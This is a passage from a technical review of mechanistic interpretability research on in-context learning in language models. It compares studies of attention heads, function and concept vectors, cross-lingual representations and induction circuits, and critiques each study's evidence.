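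Demonstration heads sometimes write strongly but with weak alignment, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that these heads reshape the subspace. The heads may instead be supplying information about the task, which would be the same for every query. The paper describes the hidden states as centred, meaning that the average over all queries has been subtracted, but does not say this of the heads' outputs. If a head adds the same vector for every query, that vector increases the head's strength but contributes nothing to the inner product with a centred $Y$. Centring the heads' outputs would distinguish between the two explanations.

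The analysis does not include MLPs. They are a likely source of stored facts, so heads may build less of the subspace than the two-stage account implies.

### Demonstrations that depend on one another

The head analysis examines only what arrives at the last token. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced the flow of information between all the positions in a prompt and found that the model may do much of its work on the demonstrations before information reaches the last token.

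The researchers studied five tasks in Gemma-2 2B. When one token attends to another, the other token's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value is the content that the head copies. To cut the connection between two positions, they replaced the keys and values for that connection with ones from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head at once.

Their simplest circuit treats each demonstration separately. Information flows from each input to its output ("Austria" to "Vienna"), then from all the outputs and the query to the last token. The next table compares this circuit with one that also has connections between demonstrations. Each prompt contains ten demonstrations.

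| Task | Full model | Demonstrations separate | Demonstrations connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | Not needed |

For capitals and capitalisation, the model evidently adjusts its representation of each demonstration in light of earlier ones, rather than just collecting independent pieces of evidence. It does this in the lower layers, mostly by passing along what kind of input or output to expect, then gathers the results at the last token in the middle and upper layers. Circuits chosen on the 2-billion-parameter model also recovered most of the accuracy of the 9-billion and 27-billion versions, although one circuit reached only 90% on capitalisation in the largest model, compared with 100% for the full model.

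An experiment with ambiguous verbs shows why the adjustment helps. "Put" is its own past tense, so "put ⇒ put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model still scored 95%, while the circuit without connections between demonstrations fell to 56%. A larger circuit with those connections reached 90%. Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the signal that the three unambiguous verbs sent to the last token with the one they would have sent if all ten verbs had been unambiguous. Accuracy dropped to 46%. An unambiguous verb such as "go ⇒ went" seems to send a signal strong enough to override its ambiguous neighbours only when the model has processed it alongside them.

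These causal results support the order in which Llama-3.1 70B seems to work, processing the demonstrations first and then the query. But they also suggest that heads writing to the last token collect partly finished results instead of building the task from scratch. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the signals from the demonstrations with signals from other valid examples of the same task, accuracy held up, so the last token depends on the task the demonstrations convey, not on their particular words. The conceptual subspace instead mainly captures differences between items.

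### Looking up labels in a task-relevant subspace

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism closer to copying. The researchers gave Llama 3 and Falcon models four labelled sentences, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and then a new sentence to classify. In their account, the model first encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, such as a colon. It then merges this encoding into the label token. Finally, attention heads at the last token find labels whose sentences resemble the new one and copy them.

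Resemblance depends on which directions a head compares. If $q$ is the hidden state at the last token and $s$ the state at a label, the head scores their match as

$$q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, s$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ project both states onto a small number of directions, at most 128 in Llama 3 70B, whose hidden state has 8,192 dimensions. Two reviews of the same film may be close in the full hidden state but far apart along the directions that separate praise from criticism. A head that compares the reviews only along those directions would pick the right label. Most heads that attended strongly to labels did not favour the correct ones, and the heads that did favour them differed partly between tasks. Each head therefore selects demonstrations using its own subspace, which is distinct from the conceptual subspace that belongs to a whole layer and holds the result.

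Cutting connections in Llama 3 8B gives this account mixed support. Accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Cutting every direct connection from the labels to the last token lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, a little over half of what the demonstrations added. Cutting the connections that merge sentences into labels lowered it by 3.4 points. If the model used the merged sentences to find labels, the two losses should be about equal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that other routes run in parallel but call their circuit dominant, which overstates the evidence for the merging step. The labels may help in part just by showing which answers are allowed.

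The study also found that Llama 3 70B does not fully use the information in its internal states. A classifier that compared each state in layer 34 with the average for each class was right 84.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 66.2% of the time. The classifier had an advantage, with 256 labelled examples to the model's four, but this is another case where decoding accuracy overstates how much of the information the model uses.

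Bakalova and colleagues tested matching by similarity directly. If heads at the last token attend to demonstrations that resemble the query, then replacing the keys with those of other valid demonstrations should misdirect them. Replacing either the keys or the last token's query vector changed accuracy by no more than four points on any of the five tasks. Both studies could be right about their own tasks. In classification, a similar demonstration often contains the label the model needs. But in the tests of the conceptual subspace, the demonstrations don't contain the answer. For example, no demonstration about Austria or China contains the capital of Germany, and none about raisins contains "moon". Label copying is therefore a poor model for these tests.

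### Heads for abstract roles

A task made of arbitrary words tests abstraction more cleanly, because word associations learned in training cannot help. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used triplets in which the third word repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). After "cat tree cat", the correct continuation of "river chair" is "river". Given two demonstrations, Llama3-70B got 95% of such problems right.

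They found three groups of heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark the third word of each demonstration as a repeat of the first or second.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict at the last token which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, fetch the word in the current triplet that has this role.

The patching experiment behind the first two groups is unusually well designed. Its two prompts would look like this, with one demonstration for simplicity:

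| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat tree cat, river chair | ABA | river |
| tree cat cat, chair river | ABB | river |

Both prompts have the answer "river", so patching a head from the second prompt into the first would change nothing if the head carried only the answer. If the head carries the role "repeat the second word", patching it should make the model output "chair", which is the answer to neither prompt. Patching the identified heads did shift the model's output towards "chair". The tests of the conceptual subspace don't include a case where the predicted word differs from both prompts' answers.

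Removing the highest-scoring heads quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the heads were gone. RSA showed that the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads grouped prompts mainly by role but still carried some information about the particular words.

This roughly parallels the sequence in Llama-3.1 70B, in which early heads process the demonstrations and the last ones produce a word. But the roles Yang and colleagues describe are task concepts, and their retrieval heads copy a word from the prompt, so those heads could not produce "moon".

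A different mechanism can also produce the same behaviour. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. These models developed symbol abstraction heads, but appeared to apply the rule by rotating the hidden state across layers, with no separate induction and retrieval heads. To test for abstract roles, they swapped the average state for one role with that for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, only 5% of answers changed this way when the models first reached 95% accuracy, so at that point they solved the task mostly by other means. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the share of changed answers to 95%. Whether a network uses abstract structure can therefore depend on how varied its training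 data were, even at the same accuracy.

### What more demonstrations change

Additional demonstrations seem to strengthen existing heads more than they bring in new ones. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracked the three groups of heads in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B from zero to ten demonstrations. Gemma's accuracy on ABA problems rose from 17% with one demonstration to 99% with ten. Over that range, largely the same heads ranked highest, and the causal scores of individual heads grew by up to eight times.

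Some of this growth would occur even if each head's share of the total effect stayed constant. The score measures the change in one word's logit lead over another, and that lead grows as the model becomes more confident in its answers. A patch that fully reverses a lead of 1 changes it by 2, while a patch that fully reverses a lead of 8 changes it by 16. Not every important head's score grew, however. The score of the leading symbolic induction head in Qwen rose from 2.2 with one demonstration to 3.5 with two, but was only 1.7 with ten.

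The stronger evidence comes from patching between prompts of different lengths. When Wessel copied the outputs of all three groups of heads from a ten-demonstration prompt into a one-demonstration prompt, Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Copying the outputs of 16 symbolic induction and retrieval heads into a prompt with no demonstrations raised it from 1% to 56%, while copying those of 16 unrelated heads had no effect. Part of these gains could come from copying the answer itself, since the two prompts shared their query. But copying the outputs of symbolic induction heads also raised accuracy when the source prompt had entirely different words. In Llama, this raised accuracy with no demonstrations from 3% to 39%, about as much as with matching words. In Gemma and Qwen, different words helped less than matching ones.

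So the later layers can follow the rule once they receive a signal for it, even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Wessel concludes that demonstrations amplify a circuit already present in the weights. An experiment with a function vector gives weaker support for this conclusion, because the vector had to be scaled to 25 times its natural size. Adding the scaled vector to a prompt with no demonstrations gave 86% accuracy, or 13% with the retrieval heads disabled. At the vector's natural size, accuracy was 2%.

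If the conceptual subspace works in a similar way, "construct" overstates what the demonstrations do. LLaMA3-70B's arrangement of objects was largely in place after one demonstration, which suggests that further demonstrations mostly refine it.

### Is copying the foundation?

All of these mechanisms could still have developed from ordinary induction circuits, which copy from earlier in the prompt. In the trained Llama3-70B, though, the two are nearly separate. Yang and colleagues found that how strongly a head performs symbolic induction has a correlation of only 0.13 with how strongly it performs ordinary induction, but 0.82 with its contribution to function vectors.

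A correlation in a finished model does not show what its training depended on. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* addressed that question by excluding copyable tokens from the loss. The main experiment trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but excluded 31.7% of those tokens from one model's loss. At the end of training, that model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model had repeated sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the restricted one with 13.3%. A third model, whose loss excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5% at that point, so a general loss of training signal did not cause the drop.

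Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads came to match repeated sequences strongly, compared with only one of the restricted model's. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that six of the restricted model's ten best matching heads lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, the restricted model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the demonstrations often contain the right one by chance. When the researchers excluded such demonstrations, the restricted model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The contrast was sharpest on three tasks involving whole sentences, where the ordinary model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when no demonstration contained the answer. The ordinary model had evidently copied labels wherever it could, much as Cho and colleagues describe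 for classification.

Such tasks therefore do not require strong copying circuits, but the restricted model could still copy to some extent, so a weak version of the circuit might be enough for other abilities to begin developing. Both models were also small and usually wrong, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each. The result may not hold for the much more capable models in which researchers have found a conceptual subspace.

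## Whether the most abstract representations drive the answers

The relation between a word and its opposite is the same in an English prompt, a French prompt and a multiple-choice quiz. If a model uses abstract concepts to answer, the attention heads that drive its answers should represent the relation similarly in all three. Opiełka and colleagues tested this and found that the heads that drive the answers are largely separate from those that represent the relation consistently across formats.

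### Function vectors and task vectors

The test builds on a method that Todd, Li and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They began with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and averaged its hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to prompts that contained only a query, the model produced the opposite of the query word 24.3% of the time.

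Using only the heads that matter worked much better. For each head, Todd and colleagues averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate no consistent relation, and replaced one head's output with its average. They averaged each head's causal indirect effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest effects, ten in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

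$$v_t = \sum_{k\in\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_k^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads, which is the same for every task. The table shows the results when the researchers added the vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network. The figures are averages over six tasks, using only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
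|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | Query only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Query only | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Like the vectors in the addition study, a function vector is an average over many queries, so it is better evidence of a task representation than the swaps by Tang and colleagues. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point have to carry out the task.

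Function vectors also work in prompts unlike those they were extracted from. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it. It even gave antonyms 52.7% of the time after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Because of results like these, researchers have often assumed that a function vector encodes the underlying concept.

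Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing using whole hidden states. They ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, took the intermediate-layer state at the final arrow, and patched it into a run that contained only the real query. Across 18 tasks, this task vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models achieved with demonstrations. It could also override the prompt. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense but the task vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, LLaMA 7B gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

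In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate function vector for each demonstration in Gemma-2 2B by preventing the last token from attending to the other demonstrations. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured that task vectors form as such sums. When some demonstrations fitted more than one task, the heads gave more weight to the unambiguous ones, as Bakalova and colleagues' results on verbs such as "put" would suggest.

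### Causal heads and consistent heads

Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations: antonym, synonym, word to category, cause to effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They tested each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and four-option multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, and ran them on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B).

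They gave each head two scores. The causal score is the average effect of patching the head, as in Todd and colleagues' method but with all three formats included. The consistency score uses RSA to compare the similarities among the head's outputs with an ideal table, which contains 1 where two prompts share a relation and 0 where they don't, whatever their formats. A head has a high consistency score if its outputs for antonym prompts, for example, resemble one another in every format and differ from its outputs for other relations. Adding up the outputs of the heads with the highest causal scores gives a function vector, and adding up those of the heads with the highest consistency scores gives a concept vector.

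The two rankings share few top heads. The next table also shows how many heads two random selections of the same size would share on average.

| Model | Heads in total | Shared among top 20 | By chance | Shared among top 100 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
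| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

So the strongest heads of each kind are almost all different. But the overlap among the top 100 is about three to seven times the chance level, so causal importance and consistency are somewhat related. The overlap may be partly because both kinds of head lie in similar layers.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped mainly by format. Within one type of question (open-ended or multiple-choice), their average cosine similarity was 0.90, even though the prompts covered different relations. Function vectors for the same relation in different types of question were nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation. They still retained some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within one type of question.

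Function vectors still grouped by format when multiple-choice prompts required the model to write out the chosen word, so answering with a letter instead of a word does not explain the grouping. Reliance on different heads in each format does not explain it either, because the three heads that ranked among the top ten in every format also produced nearly orthogonal outputs for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

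### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested each kind of vector by adding it to prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt contained three English antonym pairs, two English words with their French translations, and an English query. Without an added vector, the models tended to translate the query. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

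| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed both the relation and an instruction to answer in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly conveyed the punctuation around the answer letters. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so the language signal seems closer to "answer in a foreign language" than to "answer in French".

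Concept vectors gave nearly the same result whatever their source. In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, and concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vectors evidently encode the antonym relation rather than just English antonyms, and the model took the language of its answer from the prompt.

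Concept vectors are more general, but function vectors usually had the larger effect when the source format matched the prompt, and concept vectors did very little when the prompt contained no demonstrations. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models, measured the gap on prompts with only a query. With function vectors, the 8B model answered correctly about 50% of the time and the 70B model about 58%. With concept vectors, the rates were 14% and 2%. The researchers suggest that a function vector can start a task, whereas a concept vector can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

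The concept-vector heads may not normally play even that weaker role. The 2026 study multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, which shows that later layers can respond to an amplified concept vector, but not that they respond to one at its natural strength. Patching these heads individually, without scaling, had too little effect to place them among the leading causal heads, even when the patched output came from a prompt in a different format. In all six pairings of formats in Llama 3.1 70B, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one function-vector head and no concept-vector heads.

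### A small shared part can matter

Opiełka and colleagues argue that if function vectors contained an abstract representation of the relation, vectors for the same relation would have similar directions across formats, as measured by cosine similarity. This is true only if the shared part makes up much of the vector. Suppose the first two numbers in each of these vectors encode the format and the last two encode the relation.

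| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | $(3, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 3, 1, 0)$ |
| Synonym | $(3, 0, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 3, 0, 1)$ |

All four vectors have a squared length of 10. The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, while the two open-ended vectors have a similarity of 0.9, the same as the average in Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the last two numbers encode the relation identically in both formats, so a later layer could read it from them. Subtracting each format's average would reveal this by turning both antonym vectors into $(0, 0, 0.5, -0.5)$.

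Patching between formats suggests that the outputs of real function-vector heads are partly shared across formats. Copying one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by as much as 0.23. Copying from French prompts into the same English prompts raised it by as much as 0.41. A control that patches in a different relation is needed to rule out a general boost to plausible answers. Patching from open-ended English into multiple choice raised the probability by at most 0.02.

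The way the researchers chose the heads also makes some separation likely between heads with large causal effects and heads with high consistency scores. To answer correctly, a model has to identify the language and form of the answer as well as the relation. A head that supplies all of these could have a large causal effect but a low consistency score, because its outputs would vary with the format. The results are therefore good evidence that the heads with the greatest effect do not represent the relation in isolation, but weaker evidence that the model answers without any abstract representation of it.

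Choosing heads without a causal test does not fully explain why concept vectors are weak. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, chose heads by how far their outputs differed from those predicted by their average attention over a large body of text. Function vectors built from these heads transferred about as well as those built from causally selected ones.

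Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation and the function-vector heads might then apply it, or that the concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model doesn't need for ordinary prompts. Disabling the concept-vector heads could distinguish between these hypotheses. If they are detectors, disabling them should change the outputs of the function-vector heads. If they are a backup, disabling them should affect the model's answers mainly when the function-vector heads are disabled too.

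### Right concepts and wrong answers

The 2025 study also compared concept vectors on 168 open-ended prompts that the model answered correctly and 132 that it got wrong. The vector could match the right relation even when the answer was wrong. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads act as feature detectors and that later layers may or may not use their output.

That would mean the representation has no effect on the prompts where the model fails, but the failures may have a more ordinary explanation. A model can recognise that a prompt asks for antonyms and still not know the opposite of the query word, or give a valid opposite that the scoring doesn't accept. The researchers mention both possibilities. In either case, the model may have used the task concept and still been marked wrong. Stronger evidence would come from errors in which the model performs a different task, such as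 translating the word, while its concept vector still indicates "antonym".

The study also found the reverse case, in which the model answered well without a consistent representation. It tested "next" and "previous" with items in familiar lists, such as "Monday → Tuesday", with letters beside a marker, and with words beside a marker. Llama 3.1 70B scored 98% on the lists and 62% on the marker tasks. But no head had a consistency score above 0.16 for these two concepts, while the best head for antonyms, categories and translation scored 0.75.

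Opiełka and colleagues link this to the model's difficulty with letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and zero with the most heavily shuffled ones. Each alphabet had only 20 puzzles, and the method would miss a non-linear representation of "next". Still, we would expect this result if the model handled each version of "next" separately, because that approach would work on familiar lists and fail on new ones.

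### Examples and instructions

In both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, the model has to infer the task from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared examples with instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". To find the heads that matter for instructions, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text and patched in each head's average output from prompts with the correct instructions. Adding the resulting function vectors to prompts that contained only a query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

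Most of the 20 leading heads differed between the two kinds of prompt, with 7 shared in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. That overlap is still at least ten times what we would expect by chance. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both, so the improvement may not mean that the two vectors carry different information.

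A better test chose heads using one kind of prompt and built a function vector from their outputs on the other. This worked fairly well when the heads were chosen with instructions and the vector was built from examples, but usually less well the other way around. If both kinds of prompt relied on a single mechanism, we would not expect much difference between the two directions.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions engage different but partly overlapping mechanisms. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation. Their method selects heads by causal effect, so it would probably miss heads like those behind concept vectors, where a common representation would be most likely to appear.

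### What "context-invariant" covers

Xu and colleagues call the arrangement of concepts in their subspace context-invariant, but in a weaker sense than Opiełka and colleagues would. The contexts Xu and colleagues compare differ only in the demonstrations, never in the format, so they show successful transfer only between demonstration sets that share a format.

By this standard, function vectors are context-invariant too. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 task vectors for each task, using different demonstrations and dummy queries, and each task's vectors formed a separate cluster. The function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues extracted from a single type of question were also very similar to one another, but they changed almost completely between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Stability across sets of demonstrations therefore does not reliably predict stability across formats.

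The two studies are compatible, partly because Xu and colleagues map items and Opiełka and colleagues map relations. A model could represent the items in a form that works in many kinds of prompt, but represent the relation together with the language and layout of the answer.

They also examine different parts of the model. A function vector is the output of a few heads, whereas the conceptual subspace is taken from the whole hidden state. The subspace could contain an abstract part that doesn't affect the answer, from heads like those behind concept vectors, and another part that is tied to the format and drives the answer. Patching all 1,180 directions at once would change both parts, and the model would respond as Xu and colleagues observed.

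To separate these parts, researchers could find the subspace again with prompts such as "What do we call a dried grape?" and keep only the directions it shares with the original. If patching those directions alone restored the answer in both formats, the abstract part would be driving the answers. If only the remaining directions restored it, the finding of Opiełka and colleagues would extend from relations to items.

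### Concepts that cross languages

The best evidence that abstract item concepts drive answers comes from translation. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations and a word to translate. In one experiment, the source prompt asked for a German word to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt asked for a French word to be translated into Chinese. The two words had different meanings, such as BOOK in the source and LEMON in the target. The researchers patched the last token's entire hidden state from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time.

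| Layer patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian |

When patched at layers 12 to 16, the model answered "limone", which is correct for neither prompt. At that depth, the last token's state already specified the output language but not yet the item, so the patch changed only the language.

To change only the item, the researchers patched the states at the last token of the word being translated instead of the last token of the prompt. They replaced the states at a given layer and all later layers. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model's most probable answer was the Chinese word for BOOK. The source prompt contained no Chinese, so its states could not simply have supplied the output word. A similar result for the conceptual subspace would settle whether it carries the concept MOON or the word "moon".

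The patched states might still have represented the German word "Buch", which later layers then translated into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tried to rule this out by averaging the states for one item over prompts in five input languages. They reasoned that the average would work only if the states were language-neutral, because averaging five language-specific codes would produce an unusable mixture. The averaged state raised the probability of the correct Chinese word above the level for a single source prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages gave no such improvement.

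This argument is good but not decisive. Five separate codes could each contribute a weaker signal for the same Chinese word, and these could add up. Chinese was also one of the five input languages, so the average included the state of the word the model had to produce, which may explain some of the improvement.

A further experiment avoids the second problem. Dumas and colleagues averaged states from source prompts containing no English and inserted them into prompts that asked for a definition in English. The resulting definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when given the English word, or slightly closer. States formed during translation can therefore also guide a definition, which makes the representation flexibly deployable in Lepori and colleagues' terms.

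The averaging result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B. But Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and their prompts named each item outright. A model that has a language-neutral state for BOOK after reading "Buch" may not form the same state after reading a description of a book, which is what the reverse-dictionary task provides.

These results also suggest why function vectors carry a language signal. At the last token, Llama 2 7B appears to determine the output language before information about the item arrives, and Dumas and colleagues suggest that a function vector might do this. If so, the vector has to specify the language. If it encoded only "antonym", the model would have to get the language from the rest of the prompt, as it did with concept vectors in the Spanish test.

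## Graph structure learned from context: used or a by-product

Models learn relations among MOON, BOOK and LEMON in training, so it is hard to tell how much of their arrangement a prompt creates. Researchers can avoid this by inventing an arrangement that no training text contains. If a model forms a map of it, the map must have come from the prompt, and researchers can then test whether the model uses it.

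### A grid that exists only in the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", on a 4 by 4 grid. They generated a list of words by taking a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right of the current one. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B the list without mentioning the grid. The model only has to continue the list with a neighbour of the current word, and its accuracy is the total probability it gives to those neighbours.

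For each word, the researchers averaged the layer-26 hidden states from its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They plotted the 16 averages with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The same happened with rings and hexagonal lattices.

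Park and colleagues argue that this geometry is what lets the model predict the next word. Their main evidence is the order of events, which they track with a measure called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so the model seemed to learn the structure before it made good predictions.

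They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with two versions of an ideal memoriser, one that gives a valid answer after seeing the current word once before and one that needs to have seen it twice. By their formula, the first version would be right 98% of the time after 100 words on a 25-word grid. Llama-3.1-8B improved slowly at first and then faster, which matched neither version. But this only rules out perfect memory, because a model that copies from its context may need to see a pair of words many times before it copies reliably.

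In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the last word's state to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's first choice was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. Park and colleagues conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. The 16 words lie at different points in the plot, so a simpler explanation may be that moving "apple" to the position of "math" just makes later layers treat it as "math".

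### Induction circuits, step by step

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model can do the task without a map. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Suppose the walk goes from "apple" to "bird" and later returns to "apple".

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a record to the hidden state that the word before was "apple".
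2. When "apple" appears again, an induction head in a later layer looks for positions with the record "came after apple" and finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" to the current position, which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

If the walk has also gone from "apple" to "house", the head can attend to both positions and divide the probability between the two words. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggested that such circuits might produce most in-context learning.

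Arditi found these heads in Llama-3.1-8B by giving the model random 32-token sequences, each repeated once, and measuring where each of the 1,024 heads attended. He then zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads while the model processed the grid task.

| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Visible |
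| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 | Not tested |

Accuracy depends heavily on a few attention heads. Removing the top four induction heads lowered it to about 0.60, and removing just two previous-token heads lowered it below that. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose as the walk grew longer, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

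The second row shows that having the grid is not sufficient for accurate prediction. It does not show that the model ignores the grid, because the induction heads might be the components that read it. The third row doesn't settle the question either. Removing the previous-token heads should destroy both the grid and the accuracy if these heads build a grid that the model needs, but also if they support the grid and the predictions separately.

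### How neighbour mixing draws a grid

Arditi argues that previous-token heads create the map as a side effect, which would explain why it appears even if the model does not need it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads add some information about a neighbour to each word's state. Averaging over many occurrences of "apple" then gives a state that contains "apple" plus a little of each of its neighbours.

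Arditi tested this idea with a toy model. Each word $i$ starts as a random vector $e_i$ with 4,096 numbers and then adds the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. A PCA plot of the 16 vectors shows no structure before this step and a clear 4 by 4 grid after it.

Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so we can treat them as exactly perpendicular and give each a length of one. If the grid is large enough to ignore its edges, every word has four neighbours. A mixed vector is the sum of its own word's vector with weight 1 and its four neighbours' vectors with weight $1/4$ each, so its squared length is $1 + 4/16 = 1.25$.

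Two adjacent words share no neighbours, and the mixed vector of each contains the other with weight $1/4$. The inner product of their mixed vectors is therefore $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$, and their cosine similarity is $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$. The mixed vectors of words that are not adjacent overlap only through shared neighbours, each of which adds $1/16$ to the inner product.

| Position of the two words | Shared neighbours | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
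|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Diagonal | 2 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| Two apart in a line | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| Further apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

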